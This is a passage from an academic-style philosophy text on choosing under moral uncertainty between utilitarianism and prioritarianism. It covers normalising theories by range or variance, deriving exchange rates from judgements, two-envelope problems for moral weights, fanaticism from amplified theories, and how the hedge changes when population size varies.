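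Adding the option of helping neither person breaks the tie in one direction, and adding the option of harming the person at 16 breaks it in the other, even though both theories rank either addition as the worst option. In the last row, listing help for the person at 16 on Monday and on Friday as separate options makes the variance method favour the other person, although the day does not matter to anyone. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that Lockhart's method is immune to this kind of duplication, since copying an option never changes the best or worst value.

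The argument for accepting such results is that each theory should have an equal say. If two theories have equal credence, neither should control almost every decision just because of how we chose its units. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make this idea precise by treating each theory's values as the coordinates of a point. In the running choice between two options, the utilitarian values are the point (8, 6). Theories that give both options the same value lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the decision. A theory's influence can therefore be measured by its distance from this line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its values, so theories have an equal say when their values have equal variance.

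Measuring distance in another way can support equalizing the range instead of the variance, so they add an argument from voting theory. If we do not yet know how credence will be divided between theories, a small increase in credence in any one theory should improve the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory. They prove that only equalizing the variance meets this condition.

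They also give a case against using the range. An agent has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. The ban divides almost all options into two groups, permissible and forbidden, with a large gap between them. If the two theories are given equal ranges, a lie is as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. The agent must then tell the truth to a murderer who is looking for the agent's family. Equalising the variance instead gives less weight to theories like the ban.

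Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would avoid the effects of adding options by using every option an agent might ever face, weighted by how likely the agent thought it was before having any evidence. They recommend this partly because rescaling separately for each decision can make an agent choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

Under the wider version, the agent has to know how good a life can be to decide between two people whose lives are nowhere near the limit. Suppose the options differ only in one person's level, and every level from 0 to some maximum is equally likely. If the maximum is 50, k is 7.1 using the range and 8.7 using the variance, so the person at 64 gets the benefit in the running choice. If the maximum is 100, k is 10 using the range and 12.2 using the variance, so the person at 16 gets it. If there is no limit, the range is infinite. The variance can still be finite, but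 only because of the probabilities the agent starts with. Gustafsson finds it implausible that the right choice now should depend on probabilities the agent had in the past.

A more basic objection is that some theories have more at stake than others. In MacAskill and colleagues' comparison of humans-only and all-creatures utilitarianism, including animals makes the broader theory's range five times as large. Lockhart's method therefore makes a human life worth only a fifth as much on that theory as on the humans-only one. In another of their examples, Meursault gradually stops believing in the value of art, then of other people and finally of his own happiness. If every theory must have the same amount at stake, his own happiness has to become more important to him as he gives up the other values, then lose all its value when he stops believing in it too.

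These objections are convincing if equal variance is supposed to show how the theories actually compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on that question. They also describe a more modest use for equal variance, as a fair way to decide when theories cannot be compared at all, and MacAskill and colleagues accept it for this purpose. An agent who has some reason to choose a particular reference level doesn't need equal variance.

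### Working backwards from decisions

An agent could work out k from judgements about what to do, rather than the other way round. Jacob Ross suggested that how theories compare depends on which choices are appropriate under moral uncertainty. Stefan Riedener has developed the idea in detail.

Suppose an agent can raise one person from 100 to 121 or another from 4 to 16. Utilitarianism favours the first by 21 − 12 = 9 units, and prioritarianism favours the second by 2 − 1 = 1 unit. The agent considers how confident in utilitarianism they would have to be for the two options to seem equally good. If the answer is 60 per cent, then 0.6 × 9 = 0.4 × k × 1, so the exchange rate k is 13.5. At this rate, an agent with equal credence in the two theories helps the person at 16 in the running choice. If the answer is 50 per cent, k is only 9, and the same agent helps the person at 64. The verdict changes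 at about 52 per cent.

The agent can check the result using other choices. If k is 13.5 and their credence in utilitarianism is about 66 per cent, they should also be indifferent between raising one person from 121 to 144 and raising another from 9 to 25. If this seems wrong to them, they have to revise one of the two judgements.

Riedener shows that if an agent's judgements satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and a dominance condition, those judgements fix a single way of representing the agent as maximising expected value, including the exchange rates between theories. The dominance condition says roughly that an option is better overall if it is better on one theory and no worse on any other.

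MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the order of explanation backwards. They describe Kate, who has 80 per cent credence in ordinary views about how to spend her money and 20 per cent in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of it to the poor. It seems appropriate for her to donate, but only because we can already see that much more is at stake if Singer is right. Our judgement about what is appropriate therefore relies on the comparison between the two views and cannot explain it.

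Riedener's answer is a form of constructivism. He thinks comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation about what to do, and do not hold independently of uncertain agents. General norms for forming beliefs guide this deliberation, such as changing one's existing beliefs as little as possible. On this view, Kate is not detecting an existing comparison, and there need not be quantities of choiceworthiness that exist apart from anyone's deliberation.

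The procedure can still be useful even if MacAskill and colleagues are right about the order of explanation, because a judgement about one choice gives a k that the agent can apply to thousands of others. But it can only help an agent who has such judgements. Gustafsson points out that many different sets of judgements satisfy Riedener's conditions and lead to different choices. In the example, the answers of 50 and 60 per cent are equally consistent with the axioms.

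In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) proposes asking how much the agent would want an option if a given theory were true. The strength of a desire is a single psychological quantity, so the answers are already on one scale. He thinks we run into trouble because we ask how much value the theory gives to the option instead. He notes that we need a common scale even for two versions of prioritarianism, for instance when someone is certain that healthcare should favour the worse off but unsure by how much.

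To apply this method to the running example, the agent first supposes that utilitarianism is true and considers how strongly they want to help the person at 64 rather than the person at 16. They then suppose that prioritarianism is true and consider how strongly they want to help the person at 16 instead. If the second desire is one and a half times as strong as the first, k is 1.5 × 9.75, or about 14.6, and the person at 16 gets the benefit.

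Makins considers the objection, based on work by the philosopher Richard Bradley, that we can't compare desires held under different suppositions. He replies that we do so all the time, for example when we say that a trip to the beach is more desirable if it is sunny than if it rains.

Makins's method addresses a different question from the others. He allows self-interest to affect an agent's desires, and he doesn't require those desires to be proportional to the values in each theory. An agent's desire to help the worse-off person might grow only slightly when the prioritarian stakes double, in which case no single k applies to all choices. Makins counts this freedom as an advantage because it prevents extreme theories from dominating the agent's choices. But it is a disadvantage for someone who cares only about doing what is right and wants to know how much is morally at stake.

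### Choosing without a comparison

Some philosophers reject all of these methods because they think the theories cannot be compared. John Broome holds that this is true of almost all pairs of theories. Brian Hedden defends scepticism with an example in which we can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If one unit of average happiness has the same value as one unit of total happiness, an agent has to favour the increase unless they are more than 99.99999999 per cent confident that the average is what matters. Hedden argues that other exchange rates don't help, because one theory will swamp the other for small increases in population and the reverse will happen for large ones.

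His argument has much less force against a hedge between utilitarianism and the square-root version of prioritarianism. With a k of 9.75 and levels between 1 and 100, a small benefit counts about 4.9 times as much on prioritarianism as on utilitarianism at level 1 and about 0.49 times as much at level 100, so neither theory swamps the other.

Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues more generally that a theory consists only of its ranking of options and gambles, which leaves the unit of value arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would rule out comparisons we clearly understand, such as that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic could say that stealing has merely moved down Laura's ranking, but that would not explain why it seems sensible to avoid a small risk of doing something terribly wrong. These examples show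 that some comparisons make sense, but not that there is a correct k for these two theories.

A sceptic still needs a way of choosing, and the simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014. In the running example, an agent with equal credence in both theories may help either person. At 51 per cent credence in utilitarianism, the agent must help the person at 64, however much more helping the other person might matter to a prioritarian.

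The case of Tracy, with her 98 versions of prioritarianism, was an objection to this rule, but Gustafsson is not troubled by it. If the 98 versions belong together, we can count them as one theory, and Tracy should follow it. If they do not, prioritarianism may deserve to lose influence, because needing an arbitrary choice about how sharply its function curves is a weakness in a theory.

But by 2022, Gustafsson had given up the rule because of a problem with sequences of choices. Suppose an agent has equal credence in utilitarianism and prioritarianism and is about to read a new argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60 per cent. If the argument supports utilitarianism, they will choose between an option worth 5 on utilitarianism and 1 on prioritarianism, and a compromise worth 4 on each. If it supports prioritarianism, the compromise will be the same, but the other option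 will be worth 1 on utilitarianism and 5 on prioritarianism. The numbers for the two theories may be in different units.

An agent who follows the more probable theory never takes the compromise. If utilitarianism is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the argument supports it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always compromising is worth 4. The calculation for prioritarianism is the same. Whichever theory is true, the agent expects to do worse than by always compromising, and we can show this without comparing the theories.

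Choosing the option most likely to be right has the same result in this example, and so does equalising the range or variance separately for each choice. Gustafsson also constructs a longer example in which the agent's options do not depend on which theory the argument supports. The agent could avoid this result by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but they would then have to ignore what they learned from the new argument.

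A fixed exchange rate avoids the problem, even if the agent picked it arbitrarily. With k = 1, the agent compromises in both cases. With k = 10, they compromise if the argument supports utilitarianism and take the other option if it supports prioritarianism. This second plan has an expected value of 2.8 if utilitarianism is true and 4.6 if prioritarianism is true. Compared with always compromising, it does worse if utilitarianism is true and better if prioritarianism is true, so it is a bet on prioritarianism rather than a certain loss. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected moral value may still be the best approach for someone who thinks exchange rates are arbitrary. The protection lasts only while the rate stays the same across decisions, which gives even an agent who picked k arbitrarily a good reason to keep it.

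## Calculating the hedged ranking and testing it

Once an agent has a priority function, an exchange rate and a credence in each theory, the rest is arithmetic. A person at level w contributes

h(w) = p·w + (1 − p)·k·g(w)

to the hedged score, and the score of an outcome is the sum of these contributions.

### A milder prioritarianism

For any priority function, not just the square root, an agent who hedges ranks outcomes exactly as some prioritarian would. This is because the slope of h, p + (1 − p)k·g′(w), is always positive and falls as w rises.

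The hedged ranking is prioritarian, but it gives less priority to the worse off than g does. If w* is the reference level, a small benefit to someone at level w has a weight of p + (1 − p)·g′(w)/g′(w*). For the square root, this is p + (1 − p)√(w*/w). With p = 0.5 and w* = 16, the weight is 1 at level 16 and 0.75 at level 64, so a small benefit to the person at 16 counts 1.33 times as much as the same benefit to the person at 64. With w* = 64, the weights are 1.5 and 1, so it counts 1.5 times as much. The ratio is 2 under the square root alone and 1 under utilitarianism. In a small leaky transfer from the person at 64 to the person at 16, the hedging agent would accept losing up to 25 per cent if w* = 16 and up to 33 per cent if w* = 64, while the pure prioritarian would accept losing up to 50 per cent.

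When one person's level is four times another's, the square root always gives a factor of 2, while the hedge gives a factor that varies with the levels themselves.

| Levels compared | √w alone | Hedge with w* = 16 | Hedge with w* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| 16 and 64 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 256 and 1,024 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.20 |

The agent behaves almost like a pure prioritarian when the people affected have welfare close to zero, and almost like a utilitarian when they are very well off. So splitting credence evenly between the two theories does not give them equal influence on every decision.

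Hedging also makes the agent less averse to gambles. The pure prioritarian was indifferent between level 25 for certain and a coin toss between 16 and 36. With p = 0.5 and w* = 64, the hedged agent is indifferent between the coin toss and a certain level of about 25.4. The coin toss averages 26, so the agent will still sometimes refuse a gamble that is better for the only person it affects, though less often than the pure prioritarian.

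Multiplying h by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, so only the ratio of its two coefficients matters. That ratio is k multiplied by the odds on prioritarianism, (1 − p)/p. An agent with 50 per cent credence in utilitarianism and k = 8 therefore ranks everything, including gambles, the same way as an agent with 67 per cent credence in utilitarianism and k = 16, and nobody could tell them apart by their choices. If both then read an argument that doubles their odds on prioritarianism, they still agree about every case. Raising the exchange rate has the same effect on the ranking as raising the credence in prioritarianism, so an agent should choose k as carefully as p.

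### Testing the verdict

In the running choice, the utilitarian margin of 2 is 9.75 times the prioritarian margin of 0.205. The agent should help the person at 16 if

k × (1 − p)/p > 9.75

With w* = 16, k is 8, so the odds on prioritarianism must exceed 1.22, a credence of about 55 per cent. With w* = 64, k is 16 and a credence of about 38 per cent is enough.

The table gives the hedged margin in utilitarian units. A positive number means that the person at 16 gets the benefit.

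| Reference level (w*) | Credence in prioritarianism needed | Margin at 30% | at 40% | at 50% | at 60% | at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | −1.15 | −0.87 | −0.59 | −0.31 | −0.03 |
| 16 | 55% | −0.91 | −0.54 | −0.18 | +0.18 | +0.55 |
| 36 | 45% | −0.66 | −0.22 | +0.23 | +0.68 | +1.12 |
| 64 | 38% | −0.42 | +0.11 | +0.64 | +1.17 | +1.70 |

An agent with 30 per cent credence in prioritarianism can ignore the reference level k, at least within this range, and help the person at 64. An agent at 60 per cent need only decide whether k could plausibly be as low as 4 (the sign changes at about 10.6). At 40 or 50 per cent the choice depends on k, so thinking more about k will help more than thinking more about the arguments for prioritarianism.

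The verdict also depends on the size of the benefits. Under pure prioritarianism, the gain to the person at 16 could shrink from 6 units to 4.12 before the verdict changed. With equal credence and w* = 64, it could shrink only to about 5.53. With w* = 16, the verdict is already the opposite, but raising the gain to about 6.2 would reverse it. Parfit's doubt that well-being is precise enough for fine comparisons has some force here. If nobody can say whether the benefit is 5.5 units or 6.2, the evenly divided agent has no firm verdict at any reference level between 16 and 64.

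The agent should calculate the change in h over each whole gain, not multiply the gain by the weight for small benefits. With equal credence and w* = 16, those weights are 1 at 16 and 0.75 at 64, so multiplying suggests a tie, since 6 × 1 equals 8 × 0.75. The actual margin is −0.18 because each added unit counts for less as a person becomes better off, and this decline is steeper between 16 and 22 than between 64 and 72.

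### When the exchange rate is uncertain

Suppose the agent gives equal credence to k = 4 and k = 16. A natural response is to use the average, 10. This is just above 9.75, so an agent with equal credence in the two theories helps the person at 16.

The agent could equally well calculate how many prioritarian units a utilitarian unit is worth. The rate is then either 1/4 or 1/16, and the average is 0.156, which corresponds to an effective k of 6.4. At this average, the utilitarian margin of 2 is worth 0.31 prioritarian units. This is more than the prioritarian margin of 0.205, so the person at 64 gets the benefit. The agent's credences and the two candidate rates are the same in both calculations.

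| What the agent holds fixed | Effective k | Who gets the benefit (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The utilitarian unit | 10 | Worse-off person |
| The prioritarian unit | 6.4 | Better-off person |

The gap between the two averages would arise with other numbers too, because the average of 1/k is greater than 1 divided by the average of k whenever the agent is uncertain about k. Holding either theory's unit fixed, utilitarian or prioritarian, therefore always favours the other theory.

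This problem has the same structure as the two-envelopes paradox. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other. You pick envelope A without opening it and call the amount inside x. Envelope B contains either 2x or x/2, with equal probability. B therefore seems to be worth 1.25x on average, so it seems you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

In *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Ackermans (2025) traces one version of the error to the unit. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, then x, the amount in your envelope, is $50 when switching would double your money and $100 when switching would halve it. You would gain $50 or lose $50, and averaging the ratios misses that these amounts are equal. Ackermans proves that averaging ratios is safe when the unit has the same expected size in each case being averaged and the ratios are constant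 within each case. The total in both envelopes meets both conditions. Each envelope is equally likely to hold one third or two thirds of the total, so its expected value is half the total and there is no reason to switch.

The average exchange rate, 10, is correct if the utilitarian unit has the same expected worth whether k is 4 or 16. If the prioritarian unit has the same expected worth in both cases, 6.4 is correct. More generally, the effective k is the average worth of a prioritarian unit divided by the average worth of a utilitarian unit, both measured on a common scale. Suppose the prioritarian and utilitarian units are worth 8 and 2 on that scale if k is 4, and 16 and 1 if k is 16. The averages are then 12 and 1.5, so the effective k is 8. Other assumptions could give any value between 4 and 16.

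Credences about the ratio alone are therefore not enough. Using the total as the unit resolves the puzzle about money because the total in the envelopes is the same whichever one you picked. Doing the same here gives an effective k of about 6.7, but we have no comparable reason to think that the two moral units have a fixed sum.

### Elephants, chickens and a fixed unit

The same difficulty arises when people compare the welfare of different species. Brian Tomasik's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, gives an example in which we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. We think it equally likely that an elephant counts as much as a human and that each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, which the example assumes would make an elephant count a quarter as much. If we measure in humans, the two elephants are worth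 either 2 or 1/2, which averages 1.25, so we should help the elephants. If we measure in pairs of elephants, the human is worth either 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so we should help the human.

Tomasik thinks we can solve the problem when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose we care only about the amount of activity in certain pleasure centres of the brain, and we have measured it in humans but not in elephants. The human value is then known and only the elephants' value varies, so 1.25 is a genuine expected value. He thinks there is no solution when the uncertainty is moral. Multiplying all the values of the neuron-counting view by 1,000 doesn't change its recommendations, but it makes the average favour the human by 500.5 to 251.

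In the Reducing Suffering essay, he prefers to give up averaging and imagine a moral parliament, in which factions representing each view bargain and divide resources. A parliament helps little when there is a single benefit that can't be divided, but it does better with several decisions. Suppose our agent also has to choose between raising someone from 1 to 4 and raising someone else from 100 to 103.5. Utilitarianism favours the second person by 0.5, and prioritarianism favours the first by 0.83. The utilitarian faction has more at stake in the earlier choice (2 against 0.5), and the prioritarian faction has more at stake in the new one (0.83 against 0.205), so they can agree to help the person at 64 and the person at 1. Both factions prefer this to tossing a coin for control of both decisions, and neither needs to know k.

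MichaelStJules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, is more optimistic about averaging. He starts from a problem that Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy raised in 2018. If a chicken's interests are equally likely to count 1 per cent as much as a human's or not at all, a chicken is worth 0.5 per cent of a human on average. Helping 300,000 chickens is then better than helping 1,000 humans. But if we take the chicken as the unit, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number, so helping the humans is better on average.

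MichaelStJules argues that the human is the right unit because we know from our own experience how bad suffering is, and we would not revise that judgement if we learned that the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion. We are unsure how far other animals have something similar, which he regards as mostly a question of fact. On this view the human unit stays constant while the chicken's value varies, as Ackermans's condition requires.

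The argument works well for pain in different species, because the badness of a headache does not depend on a count of neurons. It transfers badly to utilitarianism and prioritarianism, because for a prioritarian the value of a benefit depends on how well off the recipient is, which the agent may not know. For example, an agent might take a neighbour as the reference person and feel sure how much a small benefit to this neighbour matters, but not know whether the neighbour is at level 4 or level 64, so k is either 4 or 16. Holding the value of that benefit fixed would give the average of 10. But a prioritarian cannot hold it fixed, because if the neighbour turns out to be at level 4, they conclude that helping the neighbour matters more than it had seemed.

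Uncertainty about k can also come from having two possible reference points. The agent may be unable to decide whether the theories agree about people at 4 or about people at 64. MichaelStJules concedes that his solution does not cover cases like this. His example is someone who thinks a particular unpleasant experience is either twice or half as important as the satisfaction of a particular preference. In expectation, each is then worth 1.25 times the other, so the paradox arises again within a single human life. He suggests calculating the values separately for each reference point and then combining the results with something like a parliament. He is also less confident about comparing theories that locate value in different things.

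A universal scale of value doesn't determine which unit to fix either. MacAskill and colleagues recommend spreading credence over versions of prioritarianism, which suggests fixing the utilitarian unit and gives 10. But they also treat "utilitarianism" as a class of theories that differ only in how much is at stake, so the agent has to spread credence over those as well. The sensible course is to ask where the doubt about k came from. Someone who has always been a utilitarian and wonders how much more the worse off might matter has a reason to fix the utilitarian unit. A lifelong prioritarian who is wondering about utilitarianism has a reason to fix the prioritarian unit. If the agent's history gives no reason to prefer either unit, and the verdict changes between 6.4 and 10, the agent hasn't settled the choice, and reporting an average would conceal that.

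### Highly amplified versions

A tiny credence in an enormous exchange rate can dominate the average, and a slightly larger one leaves utilitarianism with almost no influence. Suppose that, if prioritarianism is true, the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that k is 16 and gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to a version amplified a million times. With the utilitarian unit fixed, the average is

0.999 × 16 + 0.001 × 16,000,000 ≈ 16,016

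The amplified version supplies 16,000 of this. The agent should now help the person at 16 even if their credence in prioritarianism is only 0.07 per cent. With equal credence in the two views, a small benefit at level 16 counts 1.999 times as much as one at level 64, so the hedge is almost identical to pure prioritarianism.

The dominant theory is at least a reasonable one. It ranks outcomes as ordinary prioritarianism does, so the agent will not do anything that a convinced prioritarian would find strange. But the other theory no longer has any influence, and the point of hedging was to give it some.

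MacAskill and colleagues accept such domination as part of a general problem about tiny probabilities, and they refuse to avoid it by giving extreme theories zero credence. If an agent gave a theory zero credence, no evidence could ever change their mind, but we can imagine evidence that should, such as every thoughtful person we know coming to accept the theory.

They do suggest a possible way to soften the problem. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolute ban on lying. If the two theories agree about the value of a life and the ban makes lying infinitely wrong, his 1 per cent credence is enough to require him to let ten people die. But the theories may instead agree about how bad lying is, in which case saving the lives has infinite value on utilitarianism. Doug should lie as long as he has at least a ninety-ninth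 as much credence in this second comparison as in the ban.

The agent can make the same move here by also giving 0.1 per cent, conditional on utilitarianism, to a version of that theory amplified a million times. The average utilitarian unit then grows by the same factor as the average prioritarian one, and the effective k returns to 16. But this works only if the two probabilities are nearly equal. If the agent gives 0.2 per cent to the amplified utilitarianism and 0.1 per cent to the amplified prioritarianism, the effective k is about 8, and an agent evenly divided between the two theories helps the person at 64. Swapping the two figures gives an effective k of about 32, and the agent helps the person at 16 instead. It is hard to see what could justify one assignment over the other.

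The average may be infinite. MacAskill and colleagues hold that multiplying a theory's values by any positive number gives a distinct theory, so there is no largest version. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 1/2 to k = 16, 1/4 to k = 32, 1/8 to k = 64 and so on. Each version adds 8 to the average, so the average is infinite. With the prioritarian unit fixed, the same credences give an effective k of 24.

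Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that the usual remedies for tiny probabilities do not carry over to moral theories. One remedy is to cap how much any outcome can count. Suppose, for example, that a moderate theory assigns two options values of 10 and 5, and an extreme theory, in which the agent has a credence of 1 in 100,000, assigns them 5 and 1,000,000. An average weighted by credence favours the second option by about 15 to 10. If the agent first passes the values through a function that levels off at 100, the first option wins by about 10 to 5. But the cap also hides differences that should count. If one theory has 100,000 at stake and another has 10,000, both stakes become 100, so the second theory determines the choice if the agent has 51 per cent credence in it.

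A ceiling also creates a problem in our case if it applies to whole outcomes. A million bystanders at level 64 would bring the utilitarian total so close to the ceiling that the choice in our running example would barely change it. People unaffected by the choice would then influence the verdict, and the agent would have given up Separability, which both theories satisfy.

Another remedy is to ignore possibilities that we know to be false, such as a mugger's promise to use magical powers to repay us a billion times over. Baker replies that we don't know amplified theories to be false. An amplified theory gives the same verdicts as the original, for the same reasons, and is just as simple. The mugger's story fits badly with everything we know, but we have only raw intuition against the amplified theory.

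Equalising the theories' variance would remove the domination, but only by ignoring differences in stakes. In Baker's example, an agent evenly divided between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that advises taking it easy, would have to give them equal weight. Baker points out that if we accepted domination instead, searching for theories with ever higher stakes would become an urgent priority, and the search would soon lead out of philosophy and into comparative religion and mysticism. He takes this as evidence against maximising expected choiceworthiness and in favour of rivals that don't have the problem. One rival is to follow the theory with the highest credence, but Gustafsson gave up that rule because of how it handles sequences of choices.

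When comparing utilitarianism and prioritarianism, an agent can avoid domination more easily by limiting k to values that correspond to reference levels they can defend. A k of 16 million implies that the two theories agree about the value of a small benefit only when the recipient is at level 64 trillion. Someone who chose k by thinking about a comfortable life at level 64 was never unsure whether the reference level should be 64 or 64 trillion. But this limit excludes theories that nobody has refuted, so the agent no longer averages over everything that might be true.

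## Decisions that change how many people exist

Climate policy can change how many people exist, whereas in every choice so far the same people existed whichever option the agent took. In an example from Adler and Treich, unchecked warming drives humanity extinct in the twenty-fifth century, while aggressive cuts in emissions let it survive much longer. To compare such outcomes, an agent has to decide what an extra person adds to the score under each theory.

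### The constant that a fixed population hides

Adding a constant b to g adds nb to the score of an outcome with n people. This doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes when n is fixed, but it can when n varies. For example, if g(w) = √w, one person at level 64 scores 8, and so do two people at level 16. Changing g to √w + 1 makes the scores 9 and 10, so the larger population is better, while √w − 1 makes them 7 and 6, so the smaller one is better.

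Utilitarians have the same problem with the welfare zero. One person at 64 has more well-being than two people at 30 each, whose total is 60. If we lower the zero by 10, the totals become 74 and 80, so the two people have more.

Averaging would avoid both problems, because adding a constant to each person's value raises every average by the same amount. But under averaging, whether we should create someone today can depend on how well ancient Egyptians lived, and Parfit objected that their lives should be irrelevant. Averaging can also recommend creating a miserable person, because if everyone is at −50, a new person at −40 raises the average.

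### Where an added life counts for nothing

An agent who keeps the sum has to choose the welfare level at which a new life adds nothing. This can be the level of a neutral life, which requires g(0) + b = 0, or a higher "critical level", c, which requires b = −g(c). With a critical level, a new life at welfare w adds w − c on utilitarianism and g(w) − g(c) on prioritarianism, so adding a life between 0 and c counts as a loss even though that life is worth living.

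The table applies both options to lives at levels 1 and 64, with λ at 0.0144 per util.

| Function | As written | Neutral life adds nothing | Critical level of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (utilitarian) | 1 and 64 | 1 and 64 | −15 and 48 |
| √w | 1 and 8 | 1 and 8 (b = 0) | −3 and 4 |
| log w | 0 and 4.16 | Impossible | −2.77 and 1.39 |
| −e^(−λw) | −0.986 and −0.398 | 0.014 and 0.602 (b = 1) | −0.191 and 0.396 |

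The Kolm-Pollak function, in the last row, most needs correcting. As written, its values are all negative, so every added life counts as a loss, however good it is. Six people at 64 score −2.39 in total, worse than the −2.00 for a world with just one person at −48. Adding 1 to the function fixes this without affecting any choice with a fixed population.

The square root needs no correction for neutral lives to add nothing, but only because √0 is 0. The logarithm falls without limit as w approaches 0, so no finite b can make neutral lives add nothing. With a critical level, it gives finite values to lives above 0, but it counts lives just above neutral as enormous losses. If c is 16, the loss from one life at 0.00001, which is still worth living, outweighs the gain from ten lives at 64.

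Adler and Treich avoid this by separating three levels that are easy to confuse. The lowest is the zero of the Atkinson function, where priority becomes absolute. Above it is the neutral life, which is just worth living, and above that is the critical level. If the function's zero is 10 units below the neutral life, log(w + 10) − log 10 gives a neutral life a value of 0. Prioritarians who use an Atkinson function must therefore choose a zero for the function as well as the critical level that utilitarians also need.

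### Problems for the Atkinson family

Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, argues that the simplest form of prioritarianism is untenable once the population can vary, but he proposes revised forms that he considers more promising. Nebel credits him with another proof that prioritarianism conflicts with multiplicative invariance when welfare levels can be negative. The square root is undefined below zero, which matters more when an option creates people, because the new life might be worse than neutral.

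Putting the zero at the worst possible life avoids negative levels, but Nebel shows that adding up the Atkinson values then has unacceptable results. When γ is below 1, every life has a positive value, so enough lives barely better than the worst possible one are better than any number of excellent lives. When γ is above 1, every life has a negative value, so enough wonderful lives are worse than any number of horrible ones. With γ = 2, for example, a life at level w has the value −1/w, so 65 people at level 64 (total −65/64) are worse than one person at level 1 (total −1).

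The logarithm (γ = 1) has neither fault, but as written it changes sign at a level of 1 in whatever unit is used. A life at 1 util therefore adds nothing if levels are measured in utils, but about 4.6 (ln 100) if they are measured in hundredths of a util.

A critical level removes these faults, but it also removes Adler's main reason for preferring the Atkinson family. Nebel illustrates this with a critical level somewhere between 1 and 10. Adding a person at 1 to a world with one person at 10 makes that world worse. If everyone's level were multiplied by ten, the added person would be at 10 and the addition would make the world better, so the ranking would change. Nebel doesn't regard this as a reason to reject critical levels, which just need a unit, as λ does.

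### Matching small benefits or whole lives

Suppose the agent uses √w for the prioritarian value of a life at welfare level w, with neutral lives adding nothing. She multiplies this value by k = 16, so that a small benefit to someone at level 64 matters equally on both theories. A new life at level 64 then counts for 16 × 8 = 128 on prioritarianism and 64 on utilitarianism. A new life at level 1 counts for 16 on prioritarianism and 1 on utilitarianism.

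Both theories give the same weight to the last unit of a life at 64, but prioritarianism gives more weight to every unit below it. Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, describes a new person's lifetime welfare as a series of units, each worth less than the one before. Creating someone at level 10 is therefore better than giving 10 units to an existing person whose level is positive. A pure prioritarian using √w would rather create a person at level 0.5, which is worth 0.707, than give either benefit in the running example.

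If the agent instead makes the theories agree about a whole life at 64, k is 64/8 = 8. Matching small benefits at level 16 gives the same rate, so an evenly divided agent now helps the person at 64 in the running choice.

For any Atkinson function with γ below 1 and b = 0, matching small benefits gives an exchange rate 1/(1 − γ) times the rate from matching whole lives at the same level. This factor is 2 for the square root function (γ = 0.5) and 10 for γ = 0.9. For the corrected Kolm-Pollak function with λ = 0.0144, the rate at level 64 is about 175 utils when matching small benefits and about 106 when matching whole lives.

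The agent can also satisfy both conditions at level 64 by keeping k at 16 and changing b. The life has to be worth 64, so 16 × (8 + b) = 64 and b = −4, which gives prioritarianism a critical level of 16. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Level of new life | Utilitarian value | √w, k = 16 | √w, k = 8 | √w − 4, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −64 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 8 | −48 |
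| 16 | 16 | 64 | 32 | 0 |
| 64 | 64 | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 128 | 192 |

The double match makes creating a neutral life as bad on prioritarianism as creating a life at welfare level 64 is good. It also means that no new life is worth more on prioritarianism than on utilitarianism. An agent who finds this unacceptable has to give up one of the two matches.

Matching small benefits is better supported. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism with a version on which only people who exist now matter morally. They think it is obvious that the same amount is at stake on both theories in choices that affect only existing people. The theories still disagree about creating people. An agent who sets k by thinking about benefits to existing people does something similar, although utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree about those benefits only at the reference level.

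A rate based on whole lives also depends on the critical level. If both theories have a critical level of c, matching the value of a new life at 64 gives k = 8 + √c. Raising c from 0 to 16 raises k from 8 to 12, and in the running example the benefit then goes to the person at 16 instead of the person at 64. Any critical level above about 3 has the same result. The agent's view about creating people would then determine which of two existing people to help, which is hard to justify. Matching small benefits avoids this, because b has no effect on the slope of g.

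Much of the 16 to 1 difference for a life at level 1 comes from how steep the square root is near zero. The difference looks far too large, which is the strongest reason to match whole lives, but an agent who is troubled by it should reconsider the priority function before changing k. If the function's zero is 40 units below the neutral life, matching small benefits at 64 gives k = 20.4, and a new life at level 1 counts for only 1.6 on prioritarianism. With the Kolm-Pollak function and a k of 175, it counts for about 2.5.

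Another response is to apply prioritarianism only to people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared, and utilitarianism to everyone else. Holtug shows that this can make "better than" intransitive. We can illustrate the problem with √w and a k of 16:

- In outcome A, Pia is at 64 and Quinn is at 9.
- In outcome B, Pia and Quinn are both at 36.
- In outcome C, Pia is at 36 and Rosa is at 36, and Quinn never exists.

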